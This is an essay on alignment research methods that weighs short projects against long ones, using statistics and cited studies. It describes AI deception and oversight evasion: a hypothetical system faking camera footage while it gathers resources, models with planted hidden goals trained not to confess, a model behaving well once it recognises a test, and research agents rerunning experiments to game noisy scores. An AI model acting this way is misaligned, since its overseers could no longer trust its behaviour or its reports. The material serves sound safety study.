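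The early-science objection probably overlooks something that aysja's own description of Faraday suggests, which is that an experiment can be fast without having the target that a feedback loop in aysja's strict sense needs. Much of Faraday's work was play, in aysja's account. He gave a series of lectures on candles, in which he kept changing something and asking why the result was so odd. He could see quickly what happened without having a goal to measure it against. The objection therefore applies best to projects with a fixed target, such as counting how many of seven secret words each method recovers. It applies much less to the projects that Nanda wants newcomers to begin from strange behaviour, with no hypothesis.

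Lucas Teixeira, who helps run a research programme that brings people from other disciplines into alignment, gave Scholl a similar answer about Carnot, who wrote about steam engines, and Shannon, who worked for a telephone company. Teixeira says he is no expert on either period, but he would be surprised if they had gained nothing from the industrial technology of their day. He thinks quick feedback from experiments can help a research community form new concepts. He rejects the idea that, because nobody has a superintelligent system to study, researchers need long bouts of philosophy before they run any experiments.

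### Practising and doing research

Arnold agreed with much of the criticism. He accepted that researchers who limit themselves to questions with good feedback will optimise for the feedback. But his post was mainly about training, and a person can practise on exercises with clear answers without choosing her research questions that way. He also thought the existing physics exercises were inadequate, and said he would probably give up if he hadn't found much better ones within six months.

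Arnold also replied that the drift aysja feared is already happening by default. In his view, people gravitate towards machine learning work with clear feedback because they can more easily show that they are doing something plausibly real, and they neglect the harder problems. The existing alternative is to explore one direction for months or years and hope to have good research taste. If those were the only two options, he would want many people to gamble on the second, but he thought everyone should be pretty sad about it.

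So Arnold's defense of practice with feedback does not extend to short machine learning projects, which are close to what he says people drift into. His distinction between training and research is hard to apply to Nanda's schedule. The throwaway projects are training, but the sprints are also research, because a newcomer develops her long project from the ones that go well. If she judges a sprint by whether it gives clear results within two weeks, she will probably settle on a problem that does, as Bob did. She can avoid this by asking at the end of each sprint why the problem would still matter if the results kept coming, and by giving that answer more weight than the results when she chooses her long project.

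## The case for fast feedback on the hard questions themselves

A third group agrees with the critics that people drift towards whatever gives quick results, but wants to keep feedback fast and change what researchers test. A researcher who can't answer a hard question this week can look for a smaller one that she can answer, and whose answer should change her mind about the hard one.

Some theorists get fast feedback on paper by trying to break their own proposals. Arnold uses puzzles with known answers. Experimenters plant a flaw in a model and see whether colleagues can find it. People who use any of these methods soon learn when they are wrong, but they might be wrong about the real question for quite different reasons.

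### A proposal and a story of its failure

In *My research methodology* (2021), Paul Christiano, who now directs the non-profit Alignment Research Center (ARC), described how a theorist can do this. He wants to prevent egregious misalignment, in which an AI system strategically deceives people and resists their attempts to correct it. Whether a training method leads there depends on what neural networks learn and how that changes as they grow, which nobody fully knows. Christiano therefore looks for a method that would work however those facts turn out. He thinks of an algorithm, then tries to think of a plausible story in which it goes badly wrong. If he finds one, he changes or replaces the algorithm and starts again. (He also rejects algorithms that are too costly to compete with unsafe ones.)

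His simplest example is human feedback. An AI system receives video from cameras and acts through motors. Its developers train a model to predict what the cameras will show after any series of actions. People watch the predicted videos and rate them, and the developers train a second model to predict the ratings. Once in use, the system searches for a plan whose predicted video people would rate highly.

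In Christiano's failure story, the predictive model comes to capture more about the world than the people who rate the videos understand. Some plans would then gain the system influence in ways that the model predicts correctly but no rater can see. The system could use that influence to tamper with the cameras and show convincing fake footage. Such footage can look better than any future the system could really bring about, so the search settles on a plan that quietly gathers resources and fakes the videos.

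Christiano thinks something like this is pretty likely eventually but far from certain. That is enough for him to reject the algorithm, because the story is consistent with everything he knows about the world. He checks the story by filling in details. For example, the developers might have wanted a new computing cluster designed, and the system might have corrupted the benchmarks they used to estimate the cluster's performance.

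His next candidate was iterated amplification, in which AI assistants help people judge the plans. In his story, it fails because the system can predict things that happen off camera, such as what code a computer is running, using knowledge too large and tangled for the assistants to work through in pieces. He then considered imitative generalization, which searches for a model of the world that people can understand. He first imagined it failing because the system simulated the world atom by atom, but he soon saw that this was impossible, since the computer would have to simulate itself in detail. A weaker version of the story, in which the system reasons in concepts lower-level or stranger than human ones, was still plausible, so he went back to improving or replacing the algorithm.

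Christiano expects to move faster by thinking of ways an algorithm could fail than by running experiments, because it is often easier to think of one failure than to work out how the algorithm behaves in practice. But only rejecting an algorithm is faster this way. As a commenter pointed out, accepting one means ruling out every plausible failure, which may require understanding its behaviour after all. Christiano expects that even a success would rest on convincing arguments and some years of trying and failing to find a story of how the algorithm could fail.

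Christiano uses toy cases to rule methods out. A method meant to work in every case has to work in the simple ones too, so a single toy case where it fails is enough to reject it. The modular addition research relied on successes in tiny networks carrying over to large ones, which is a much stronger assumption. People object that real networks won't reason as simply as the ones in Christiano's stories. He replies that he hasn't seen any alignment scheme that works because a model is complicated. A bigger, messier model is more likely to have some part that is easy to understand, but less likely to be easy to understand throughout. He grants that a scheme could handle simple reasoning and fail on complex reasoning, in which case he would start with the simple cases and then move on to the complex ones.

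In 2021 he put the chance of finding a strategy with no plausible failure story at 25–50%. He also thought there was perhaps a 50% chance that no big theoretical insights were coming and only empirical work would matter, so he wanted people to do theoretical and empirical work at the same time.

### Theory with a number to beat

ARC's best-known earlier problem was ELK, the one that Alice gave up on. In *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025), a visitor thought ELK made philosophical sense but had trouble seeing what experiments anyone could run on it with current models. ARC's *Competing with sampling* explains that in 2025 the centre turned to a goal that its researchers can score.

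Suppose developers want to know how often a model will do something catastrophic. Running it on random inputs and counting the catastrophes takes far too long if they are rare. For example, if a catastrophe requires three independent things to go wrong at once, each with a probability of one in a million, the chance of all three is 10⁻¹⁸, and counting would take about 10¹⁸ runs. Someone who understood that structure could estimate each probability separately, with about three million runs in total, and multiply the results.

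Estimating a network's average output from N random runs gives an expected squared error equal to the variance of the output divided by N. ARC's matching sampling principle is the conjecture that, given a good enough explanation of any network's structure, an estimator can do at least as well in the same time, on average over the questions it has to answer. The estimator must also be "mechanistic". ARC has no formal definition of the term, but it roughly means that the estimator doesn't rely on the assumption that the network will behave on untested inputs as it does on tested ones. This matters for alignment because a deceptive model might behave well on every input its developers try.

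Researchers can run an estimator and a sampler on the same problem and compare their accuracy. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), which gives one ARC researcher's own view, reports that one algorithm beats sampling on simple networks with random weights. The centre can give similar problems to outside academics, and ARC has helped launch a public contest to improve its algorithms.

The same researcher acknowledges that ARC doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of how to find the structure in a network and pass it to an estimator. He also can't say how ARC's methods would distinguish a good output from one that only looks good. The clearest successes so far involve random networks, while alignment needs results on trained ones, so critics could fairly suspect ARC of studying random networks because they are easier. ARC responds that an estimator that does at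 least as well as sampling on every network should do much better than sampling on highly structured networks, such as trained ones.

In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Christiano puts the chance of achieving ARC's most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete at about 10%. He gives less than even odds to the riskier of its two main bets, that explaining what a network does is not much harder than training the network to do it. But he thinks that if ARC is going to fail, there is a significant chance its researchers will know within 6 to 12 months. That would be quick feedback on a research direction compared with the years Garriga-Alonso spent on Bayesian methods.

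### Puzzles with answers at the back

Arnold wants to train people rather than test alignment methods. In *Feedbackloop-first Rationality* he calls the feedback loop the primary product, and he hopes to eventually teach research taste in unfamiliar fields. He started with *Thinking Physics*, a collection of puzzles that need little mathematics. Someone using his method works on a puzzle until she is 95% confident in her answer, checks it, and asks how she could have solved the puzzle better. She grades herself mainly on whether she learned something about how to think.

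The 95% confidence target gives her feedback on her calibration as well as her physics. If her 95% were accurate, she would get about one puzzle in 20 wrong, and the chance of getting four or more wrong in 20 would be under 2%. Four mistakes in her first 20 puzzles would therefore be good evidence that she stops checking too early.

Arnold also wanted her to ask, over longer periods, whether she was improving at the puzzles and at her job. He first planned to work up from puzzles to vaguer tasks, such as research projects lasting about a week. But the people at his trial workshops had days rather than months to spare, so he began asking them which skills they lacked at work and whether they could invent an exercise for one. He came to think that training works best when people both work up from puzzles and practice the skills they lack at work.

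A commenter suggested judging feedback by its speed, its noise and how much information it carries. *Thinking Physics* gives fast feedback with little noise, but it is less clear how closely its puzzles resemble alignment. One of Arnold's concerns about alignment is that people may have to get something right on the first try. Wentworth mentions an exercise that seems closer in that respect, which is to solve a Baba Is You level in a single attempt. The player has to plan the whole solution before she moves, and she learns of a false assumption as soon as she carries out the plan.

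Arnold sketched an expensive experiment to test whether such practice works. A large group would spend a few months on hard problems from very different fields, each person taking them in a random order and predicting along the way whether their current approach would succeed. If people who met a problem late in the programme did better on it than those who met it early, the training would probably have helped. A control group would skip most of the programme. The experiment would directly test Scholl's guess about practice on trivial problems. But when Arnold published the plan in 2023, he had tried his programme for only a couple of weeks, and he said it was too early to tell whether it worked.

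### Hiding a goal and looking for it

Researchers can use model organisms to partly overcome the shortage of labelled examples that Smith and colleagues describe. In an auditing game, one group trains a hidden goal into a model and another group tries to find it.

Marks and colleagues ran such a game in 2025. That December, Nanda's team at Google DeepMind published *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which praises the work but calls the game a far from perfect stand-in for the real problem. The searchers had a dataset that included a small fraction of obviously suspicious documents from the model's training, so some solutions amounted to a clever text search. Nanda's team doubts that this would work on a real hidden goal.

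*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) turned the game into a benchmark with 56 models. The researchers chose 14 behaviours, including flattery, opposition to AI regulation and secret loyalty to a country. They planted each one in two ways, by training on conversations that showed the behaviour or on documents that described it. Then they trained the models not to confess, again in two ways. An AI agent investigated each model with various tools and made ten guesses, and the researchers counted a success if any guess was right.

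With only ordinary chat, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. This rose to 58.0% with its best tool, which used a second model to write many varied openings for the target to continue as plain text. Sparse autoencoders and the logit lens, which the newcomer used on her taboo models, helped little. Most of the best tool's gains came from models that had learned their behaviour from documents, where the agent using it succeeded more than 80% of the time. The gains were modest on models trained on conversations, and mostly disappeared when those models had also received the tougher training against confessing.

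Sheshadri and colleagues also found that some tools that did well in quick tests in isolation didn't help the agent in a full investigation. Sometimes the agent barely used the tool, couldn't tell signal from noise, or saw the evidence and drew no conclusion. The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, so a stronger model might do better. Still, the quick tests poorly predicted the results of slightly slower ones within a single benchmark, and the gap between that benchmark and a dangerous future system is much larger.

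### Tying the task to a goal

Google DeepMind recommends a more general version of this approach. A researcher first names an intermediate aim, called a North Star, that would really help advanced AI go well, such as being able to identify hidden goals in powerful future systems. She then picks a proxy task that she can use to measure progress towards it on today's models. If success on the task wouldn't make her believe she had got closer to the North Star, she should pick a different task.

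The team learned this partly from its own work on sparse autoencoders, which took up much of 2024. It measured progress by how accurately the tools reconstructed a model's activations with few features, and these measurements improved. But nobody knew what level of error would be good enough, or what a smaller error meant. The researchers learned much more once they tested the tools on specific tasks. For example, they had predicted that classifiers built on sparse autoencoders would perform better on unfamiliar data, and this was mostly false.

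One of the DeepMind researchers' favourite examples comes from Anthropic, whose alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5 unexpectedly showed a misalignment rate of 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests and behaving well in them. When Jack Lindsey's team subtracted a direction associated with recognising tests from the model's activations, the rate rose to roughly 8%. The ultimate goal is to stop future models from acting differently when they know they are being tested, and a current model that does this is a fairly good proxy for them. The direction might also have contained something that caused bad behaviour. DeepMind's researchers don't think it did, but they say anyone doing such work has to check.

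Lindsey is wary of relying on such tasks too early. He finds them useful as a final check but not especially helpful during the research. One project he supervised began with the vague question of what a model's "assistant" character is, and its researchers explored for a month or two before they had anything to measure. Google DeepMind accepts that exploring this way can work very well, but attributes the success of Lindsey's team partly to unusual access to new models and to great research taste, which newcomers lack.

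### A week on a hidden goal

Suppose a newcomer wants to know whether people would notice a model hiding its goal. That question could occupy a career, so she narrows it to a week-long project. Her long-term aim is to identify hidden goals in future systems, but for this project she asks whether she can find planted behaviours in the smaller models that Sheshadri and colleagues released, without also finding them in models that have none.

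On Monday a colleague picks eight models with different planted behaviours, adds four copies of the original model, and hides the labels. The copies test whether the newcomer reports hidden behaviours where there are none. She decides to spend one hour on each model and make one guess, which can be "nothing hidden". She predicts that ordinary chat will find a quarter of the planted behaviours and that a tool for writing many varied openings will find three quarters.

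She spends Tuesday on six models, four of them with planted behaviours, using only chat. On Wednesday she investigates the other six with the tool. On Thursday her colleague reveals the labels. She found one of the four planted behaviours by chat and three of the four with the tool, as she had predicted, but she also wrongly concluded that one of the unmodified models was secretly promoting itself.

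Before celebrating, she works out how much this shows. If the tool made no difference and she was going to find four of the eight anyway, a split at least as uneven as this one would still happen about 49% of the time. So she has learned very little about the tool. She learns more from rereading the conversations, where she sees that one model she missed had twice steered an answer towards the same country, and that she had read past it. On Friday she writes her post-mortem and lists what the week left untested:

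- whether a goal that nobody planted would show up in the same ways
- whether she could catch a model that knew about the audit and was clever enough to plan around it, when these models had only learned not to confess
- whether she would notice anything if one model in a thousand had a hidden goal, instead of two in three
- whether she would recognise a goal that nobody had thought to put on a list of 14
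- whether any of this works on a model more capable than the person or agent auditing it

The list shows her which assumption to attack next and how much of the original question she had to give up to get an answer by Friday.

### Who judges the story

Christiano's method relies on someone's sense of what is plausible instead of an experiment. In the comments on *My research methodology*, the alignment researcher Rohin Shah asked how he tells when a failure story is good enough to make him abandon an algorithm. Christiano replied that he treats a story as plausible until proven implausible. Shah worried that one story would then rule out every algorithm, because nobody can fully control what a model learns and it could always do something terrible in some new situation. Christiano wants a more specific story than that, so he asks how the model is thinking and why this leads to disaster, and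 keeps adding details until the story contradicts itself or he is fairly convinced. He agreed that this takes discretion. The method would probably be even harder for a newcomer than for Shah, who said he didn't feel able to apply it himself.

Christiano's own experience suggests that the judging can also be slow. He remembers discussing a serious difficulty for iterated amplification in about 2016, involving translation by people who know only one of the two languages. Until mid-2017 he still thought something like amplification might work without too many big changes. By early 2018, more than a year after he had an early version of this failure story, he thought amplification needed more fundamental additions. He had moved to applied work in the meantime, and says he didn't yet have a clear idea of what a safe system would require.

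Christiano defends the vagueness by comparing his method to early cryptography, where people told stories about how someone might learn a secret and only gradually turned those stories into formal definitions. If alignment follows the same path, telling failure stories could help a young science find the concepts that aysja says it lacks. This hope is reasonable, but cryptographers could eventually state their definitions exactly, and he admits that nobody can make a story about the whole world fully precise.

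### Who planted the flaw

Auditing games are easier to judge because someone knows the answer, but planted flaws may differ from ones that arise unplanned. The AuditBench results are a reason to take this concern seriously, since changing how the researchers planted a behaviour was enough to remove most of a good tool's advantage. Sheshadri and colleagues vary the planting method for this reason. Varying it shows how much a result depends on the method, but it can't cover a goal that a model acquired without anyone planting it.

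Google DeepMind researchers share some of this doubt. They think model organisms are good enough for useful projects, but demand a more convincing North Star and proxy task from such projects than from studies of worrying behaviour in deployed models. They warn that a lie detector that only catches open admissions could still score very well on a benchmark. *Balancing rigor and utility*, a sympathetic review, argues more generally that the harder people optimise a proxy, the more likely it is to drift from its North Star. The DeepMind team's remedy is to keep looking for ways the two could diverge, and to change the task when they do. For some problems the team sees no good proxy yet, and would usually rather wait for more capable models than study a bad proxy.

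Another objection is that measurable tasks and short deadlines bring quick wins but make breakthroughs less likely. The team concedes this might be true, and its members disagree about how much undirected research the field needs. But researchers can work on hard problems under short deadlines. The team is happy for a researcher to pick a difficult problem, try one approach for two weeks and, if it fails, try another approach to the same problem. Under Nanda's schedule for beginners, the newcomer would by default move to a new project after her week of auditing. If she followed the team's advice instead, she would keep her question about hidden goals and spend the next two weeks on models whose secrets came from a different kind of training.

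## How much a short project can teach about one's judgment

People on all sides think that researchers learn by finding out when they were wrong. Advocates of short projects also think that a newcomer who finds this out forty times a year will develop better judgment than one who finds it out twice. Simple statistics show when that holds. The examples below use invented numbers because no one has measured the real ones.

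### Forty projects or two

Suppose 30% of a researcher's ideas turn out well, but she doesn't know this and wants to estimate the rate from her record. After n projects, the standard error of her estimate, which is roughly how far off it will typically be, is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the true rate. In forty working weeks she can finish two twenty-week projects, for a standard error of 0.32, or forty one-week projects, for a standard error of 0.07.

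With an error of 0.32, she has learned almost nothing. There is a 49% chance that both long projects will fail, and she may then decide she has no talent. Suppose instead that she only wants to know whether her hit rate is 30% or 50%, and starts out thinking the two equally likely. Her best guess will be right 62% of the time after two projects, which is hardly better than a coin toss, and about 90% of the time after forty.

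Her overall hit rate is probably less useful to her than, say, knowing which kinds of idea tend to work. If her forty projects cover eight kinds of idea, she has five projects for each, and the standard error for each kind rises to about 0.20. The formula also assumes that the projects are independent. If she runs them all on the same small model with the same code, one hidden fault can spoil many of them. Even if the correlation between the outcomes of any two projects were only 0.05, her forty projects would give about as much information as fourteen independent ones. So the variety of projects matters as well as the number, as Nanda says.

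### Errors that don't average out

Doing many short projects averages out luck, but not a consistent bias. Suppose short projects misstate the long-run value of some kind of idea by an average of b, and luck adds random error with standard deviation s to each result. After n projects, the expected squared error of a researcher's estimate is b² + s²/n. More projects reduce only the second term.

With s set to 1, a b of 0.5 means a bias half as large as the usual effect of luck on a single project. Two unbiased long projects have an expected squared error of 0.5. Short projects compare with that as follows.

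| Bias (b) | 10 short projects | 40 short projects | 200 short projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| 0.3 | 0.19 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.26 |
| 0.7 | 0.59 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| 1.0 | 1.10 | 1.03 | 1.01 |

Forty short projects beat the two long ones only when the bias b is below about 0.69. Even infinitely many short projects would raise that limit only to 0.71. When the bias is substantial, the first ten or so short projects provide most of the benefit.

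Doing more short projects makes a researcher more confident, even if they all mislead her in the same direction. Suppose a kind of idea is worth nothing in the long run, but short projects overstate its value by 0.7. After forty of them, she will estimate its value at around 0.7, with a standard error of 0.16. By the usual standards, that is very strong evidence for a false conclusion, and she will see nothing wrong in her records. After two long projects, her standard error would be 0.71, so she would know her estimate was uncertain.

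If short projects make every kind of idea look better or worse by the same amount, the bias does little harm, because a researcher can still rank the kinds correctly. It does more harm when it favours some kinds over others. An idea that produces a striking plot within days will look better than it is, while one that needs two months of groundwork will look worthless. A researcher who trusts these results will drift towards streetlighting (choosing problems because they are easy to study), even if nobody rewards her for it.

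The comparison also assumes that the long projects are unbiased, which is doubtful for the hard questions. Four months of success on current models could mislead her about more capable ones just as badly as a week of success. If both kinds of project have the same bias, they differ only in how much luck affects them, and forty short projects are clearly better. But a long project tests an idea more thoroughly. If that halves the effect of luck on each long project, short projects are better only when b is below about 0.32.

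So the answer depends almost entirely on b, which the formula doesn't determine. For tactical judgment, b should be small, because a short project involves the same kind of decision that she wants to get better at. For strategic judgment, b depends on how far lessons from small problems carry over to hard ones.

### What a beginner's failure is worth

So far she has known whether each idea worked, but a beginner often doesn't. Suppose again that 30% of her ideas are good. Because she is inexperienced, she gets a good idea to work only 60% of the time, and bugs or flukes make 15% of the bad ideas seem to work. Out of 200 ideas, 60 are good and 36 of those work, while 21 of the 140 bad ones seem to work.

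Her apparent hit rate is 57 out of 200, or 28.5%, which is very close to the true rate of 30%. But more than a third of her successes are false, and 24 of the 143 ideas she gives up on were good. A failed project lowers the chance that its idea was good from 30% to 17%, which is weak evidence against it. To learn which of two kinds of idea is better, she needs about five times as many projects as someone who gets clean results, so her forty projects give her about as much information as eight clean ones would.

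She also learns less about her own taste from borrowed ideas. Nanda recommends them to beginners for good reasons, but a borrowed project's outcome mostly reflects the judgment of whoever had the idea. If thirty of her forty projects came from a mentor or a published paper, only ten test her own choices, and the standard error of her hit rate doubles to 0.14. The other thirty can still teach her how to run a project.

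A researcher also has to work out why a project failed. She may have made fifty decisions about the model, the data, the controls and when to stop, and she gets one outcome for all of them. Short projects help because they involve fewer decisions, and written predictions and post-mortems help too. But she has to diagnose the failure with the same judgment she is trying to train. If she tends to blame the idea when the real cause was a bug, she will make that mistake every week, and the noise in her results will become a bias in her judgment.

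### Forty failed grant applications

The best data on repeated failure come from outside AI. Yin, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying the dynamics of failure across science, startups and security*, studied three very different groups of people who kept trying:

- scientists who submitted 776,721 applications for the R01, a research grant from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), between 1985 and 2015
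- people involved in 58,111 start-ups with venture capital funding
- 3,178 terrorist organisations, which carried out 170,350 attacks

Success meant winning the grant, taking the company public or selling it for a high price, or killing at least one person. The unsuccessful group consisted of those whose last attempt had failed and who hadn't tried again for at least five years.

Yin and colleagues built a model that combines luck and learning, because neither alone could explain the records. Luck alone couldn't explain why the last failure before a success was typically better than the first. Steady learning should have made long runs of failure rare, but they were more common than even luck would predict. In the model, each attempt has many components, such as the budget and the preliminary data in a grant application. For each component, a person either makes a new version, whose quality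 is random, or reuses the best version from their last k attempts. The better that version is, the less likely they are to replace it.

Later progress depends sharply on k, the number of past attempts a person remembers. Suppose a component scores 0.9 out of 1 and its owner has a 25% chance of replacing it on each attempt. Someone who remembers only the last attempt loses the good version as soon as they replace it with a worse one. Someone who remembers two can go back to it, and loses it only if they replace it twice in a row, which has about a 6% chance. With these settings, the first person soon stops improving, while the second keeps getting better and also gets faster, because they have less to redo. Someone who remembers three improves faster still, but remembering more than three doesn't speed up improvement any further.

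The data fit this fairly well. Among people who eventually succeeded, the gaps between failures got shorter. For the NIH applicants, the pattern implies that if the first gap lasted a year, the eighth would last about six months. Among those who never succeeded, the gaps didn't shrink in this way. The groups had begun to differ by the second gap, though the difference was weak for terrorist attacks. In a test on the grant data, the timing of someone's first three failures could be used to tell a future success from a future failure about 70% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

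In the model, speed is a by-product of keeping what works, so newcomers who hurried without keeping anything would gain nothing. The causation could also run the other way. Everyone in the unsuccessful group eventually stopped, and people who are losing interest or running out of money may slow down before they give up. An encouraging review could make a scientist reapply sooner and also be a sign that the proposal was nearly good enough.

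Yin and colleagues checked some alternative explanations. The results held when they left out revised grant applications, and the two groups had performed about equally well on their first attempts. They also thought it unlikely that the unsuccessful people were simply putting their effort elsewhere, because the pattern appeared in three very different fields. But they couldn't observe the supposed cause directly. They used subject terms in grant abstracts to show that successful applicants introduced fewer new elements over time, and they lacked the abstracts to check whether unsuccessful applicants behaved differently.

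The most important finding for the argument about short projects is that the two groups had failed about the same number of times, so more attempts alone did not separate them. In a preprint of the paper, Yin and colleagues called it ironic that, in their model, the people who stagnate work no less than the others and make more changes, many of them to things that were already good.

A newcomer who changes topic every week can still build on her past attempts if she carries over her controls, code and habits. For example, the one who spent two hours on nonsense before checking her inputs now checks them first in every project. If she starts from nothing each week, forty projects may teach her little more than five. In either case, she would be learning to do better by a standard that someone else had set, as the grant applicants were. The study did not measure whether the funded research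 was worth doing.

### What AI agents change

AI agents can now write and run much of the code in a short project. Suppose they cut it from a week to a day, so that a newcomer can finish 200 in a year instead of forty. This barely affects the earlier comparison, since the largest bias at which short projects still win goes from 0.69 to 0.70. But agents should speed up long projects too. If she could finish ten of those a year instead of two, short projects would win only while b was below about 0.31. So faster work in general makes the bias of short projects matter more. (Agents can't shorten every wait, of course. She would still need time to find out whether other researchers used her results or whether they held up on the next generation of models.)

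Agents might also make each result more informative by removing execution errors. If a researcher's good ideas worked 90% of the time instead of 60%, a failure would be much stronger evidence that the idea was bad. But an agent can also produce a convincing plot from a broken experiment. If that made 45% of her bad ideas seem to work instead of 15%, she would be no better at comparing kinds of idea than she was without the agent.

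In September 2025 Nanda wrote that he was struck by how much better his scholars had been six months before than a year before. The scholars are newcomers he supervises in MATS, a mentoring programme in which they usually spend several months on a paper. He attributed a good part of the improvement to better language models. His testimony is useful because he sees many beginners, but he was judging people together with their tools, and a better coding assistant can help a scholar produce better research without any improvement in judgment.

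### Six dead ends in fourteen hours

If agents take over the experiments, a newcomer has to rely on their account of what failed. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, give a reason to be careful about that. They gave the central question of each of two unpublished papers to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 of model usage and additional computing power. One question was how to describe and control a language model's personas, and the other was how to detect that data had shifted away from what a model was built to handle. The original authors then graded the agents' papers as they would conference submissions.

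The agents did all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, though people had to patch a software bug, extend the deadline and ask for clearer writing. The original authors thought the agents' first hypotheses were reasonable and similar to their own early ideas. But they scored the two finished papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

Much of the trouble came from how the agents treated quick results. The one working on shifted data gave up on all six approaches it considered within fourteen hours, based on small tests and artificial data, with about 110 hours left. It then wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could work, which Viet Nguyen, who reviewed it, called "a huge leap". The other agent had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both started with their most ambitious idea, so dropping ideas too readily left them with the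 weakest. David Africa, who reviewed the personas paper, noticed that the agent's hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one."

These agents got plenty of fast feedback. They also sent their drafts to AI reviewers, which raised many of the objections that the human experts later raised. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and claiming less. A beginner could easily do the same over a series of five-day projects if she treated each weak test as proof that an idea doesn't work. If she delegates the tests to an agent, she may see only its conclusion that there was nothing to find.

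Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI system had written them. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of them are known for doubting that runaway AI self-improvement will happen soon, which could have affected how they read the logs. A second run on the shifted-data question, with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, failed in much the same ways. The team plans to test newer models, and the result could change quickly.

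### A hundred and fifty tries against one

Agents do much better when they can score their own work. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had teams of five agents look for training methods to reduce ten known problems, such as deception and sycophancy. An agent proposed a method, trained a small model for about half an hour, got a score and tried again, for up to 48 hours. The score combined three to five public benchmarks and measured the share of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result that the method closed.

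For comparison, 28 recruited researchers with an average of two and a half years in AI safety submitted 30 ideas for seven of the problems. Each had written a paper on at least one of the problems and had up to eight hours per idea. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

However, the people submitted their ideas without ever seeing a result, while the agents learned from every score, so Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison. They also point out that the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 noisy scores. There were only about four human ideas per problem. Even if every method were equally good, the best of 150 scores would beat the best of four by around 1.6 standard deviations on average, from noise alone. Some agents tried to exploit this noise by rerunning an unchanged method in the hope of a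 luckier score. These reruns made up 26 of the 39 methods that Chen and colleagues excluded for cheating.

Thirty new runs that started from a human idea did no better than 30 runs without one. This suggests that current agents may not need an experienced researcher to set their direction when the target is a fixed set of benchmarks. But someone had already chosen the problem and the benchmarks, and those choices involve most of the strategic judgment.

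One of their side experiments shows how a bias can affect many quick results. They asked three teams of agents to make a model resist jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around its safety training, and scored each team on a single benchmark. Together, the teams trained and scored 453 methods. All three improved on their own benchmark, and in two of the teams a typical agent's best method closed more than two thirds of the gap. But on benchmarks the teams hadn't seen, the winning methods made almost no difference on average.

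The main experiment, which scored each method on several benchmarks at once, did much better. For all ten problems, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. In the formula, testing each method against several benchmarks seems to have reduced b, which testing more methods against one benchmark had not done. A newcomer could do something similar by checking a result on another model or with another measure before starting the next project.

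None of these studies measures whether short projects improve a person's judgment. Nanda was describing what people produced with better tools. Kirgis and colleagues tested the judgment of agents, and Chen and colleagues gave each human idea one score without letting its author learn from it. Kirgis and colleagues came closest to testing human judgment when they surveyed twelve of their collaborators before sharing any results. Ten correctly expected the agents to take shortcuts that a skilled researcher wouldn't. But nine of the eleven who answered a question about engineering wrongly expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix.

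The setup that Chen and colleagues built could provide a more direct test. A newcomer could rank thirty proposed methods, have agents implement them all, and compare her ranking with the scores a day or two later. After a few months, she would know whether she was getting better at predicting what raises a benchmark score. To learn whether she was also getting better at choosing problems, she would need different outcomes, which would take much longer to arrive.

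## Whether judgment formed on small problems carries over to hard ones

A newcomer who spends a year on short projects hopes to use what she learns on bigger questions later. Psychologists have studied this kind of carryover, which they call transfer, for more than a century. They find that practising one task makes people somewhat better at similar tasks and hardly better at dissimilar ones. It isn't obvious whether a hard alignment question is similar enough to a five-day project for judgment to transfer. The field's history offers a little evidence, because researchers have several times carried a finding or a method between tiny models and larger ones.

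### Algebra, geometry and Chinese

In *Cognitive training*, Gobet and Sala define near transfer as using a skill in a closely related domain, as when studying algebra improves someone's geometry. In far transfer the domains are only loosely related, as when studying algebra improves someone's Chinese.

Much of the evidence comes from programmes in which people practise memory tasks, video games, music or chess to become sharper in general. *Near and Far Transfer in Cognitive Training* (Sala, Aksayli and colleagues, 2019) combined 14 meta-analyses of such programmes, covering 21,968 participants. Adults who trained their working memory did better on other memory tasks by about 0.14 standard deviations, after corrections for placebo effects and journals' tendency to publish positive results. That would move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 56th.

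On reasoning, language and other dissimilar tasks, the same kind of training seemed at first to help adults by 0.12 standard deviations. The benefit fell to 0.09 when the comparison group had also done something mentally demanding, and to −0.01 after the correction for publication bias. Video games and music gave much the same result. (For chess there were too few studies with a suitable comparison group to say much.)

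These results don't apply directly to someone learning a profession. The programmes were meant to raise general mental ability, which a week-long project on a taboo model isn't expected to do. A newcomer learns facts, code and methods in the field where she will keep working. She also has years to learn, while these studies tested people immediately after training.

Sala and colleagues favour an explanation that is more useful to her than the numbers, the common elements theory of 1901. It holds that people transfer a skill to the extent that the old and new tasks share features. Checking inputs and running a control are part of nearly every experiment, so those habits should carry over well. Deciding whether to spend another afternoon on an odd plot has much less in common with deciding whether a research direction is worth two years. Sala and colleagues also cite evidence that experts perform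 significantly worse when they move from their own field into one of its sub-domains, so even a small change of subject may make performance worse.

People who excel in several fields may simply learn faster than others, without carrying any skill from one field to the next. So if a researcher does brilliant work on toy problems and later on hard ones, it doesn't follow that the toy problems trained her.

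### A clock with 113 hours

Modular addition, once a popular toy problem, is like adding hours on a clock. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out how a tiny network does it on a clock with 113 hours, where 100 + 20 = 7.

The network was a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, but with only one layer. It trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers, and soon memorised those but failed on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, it rather suddenly began to get nearly all of the remaining pairs right.

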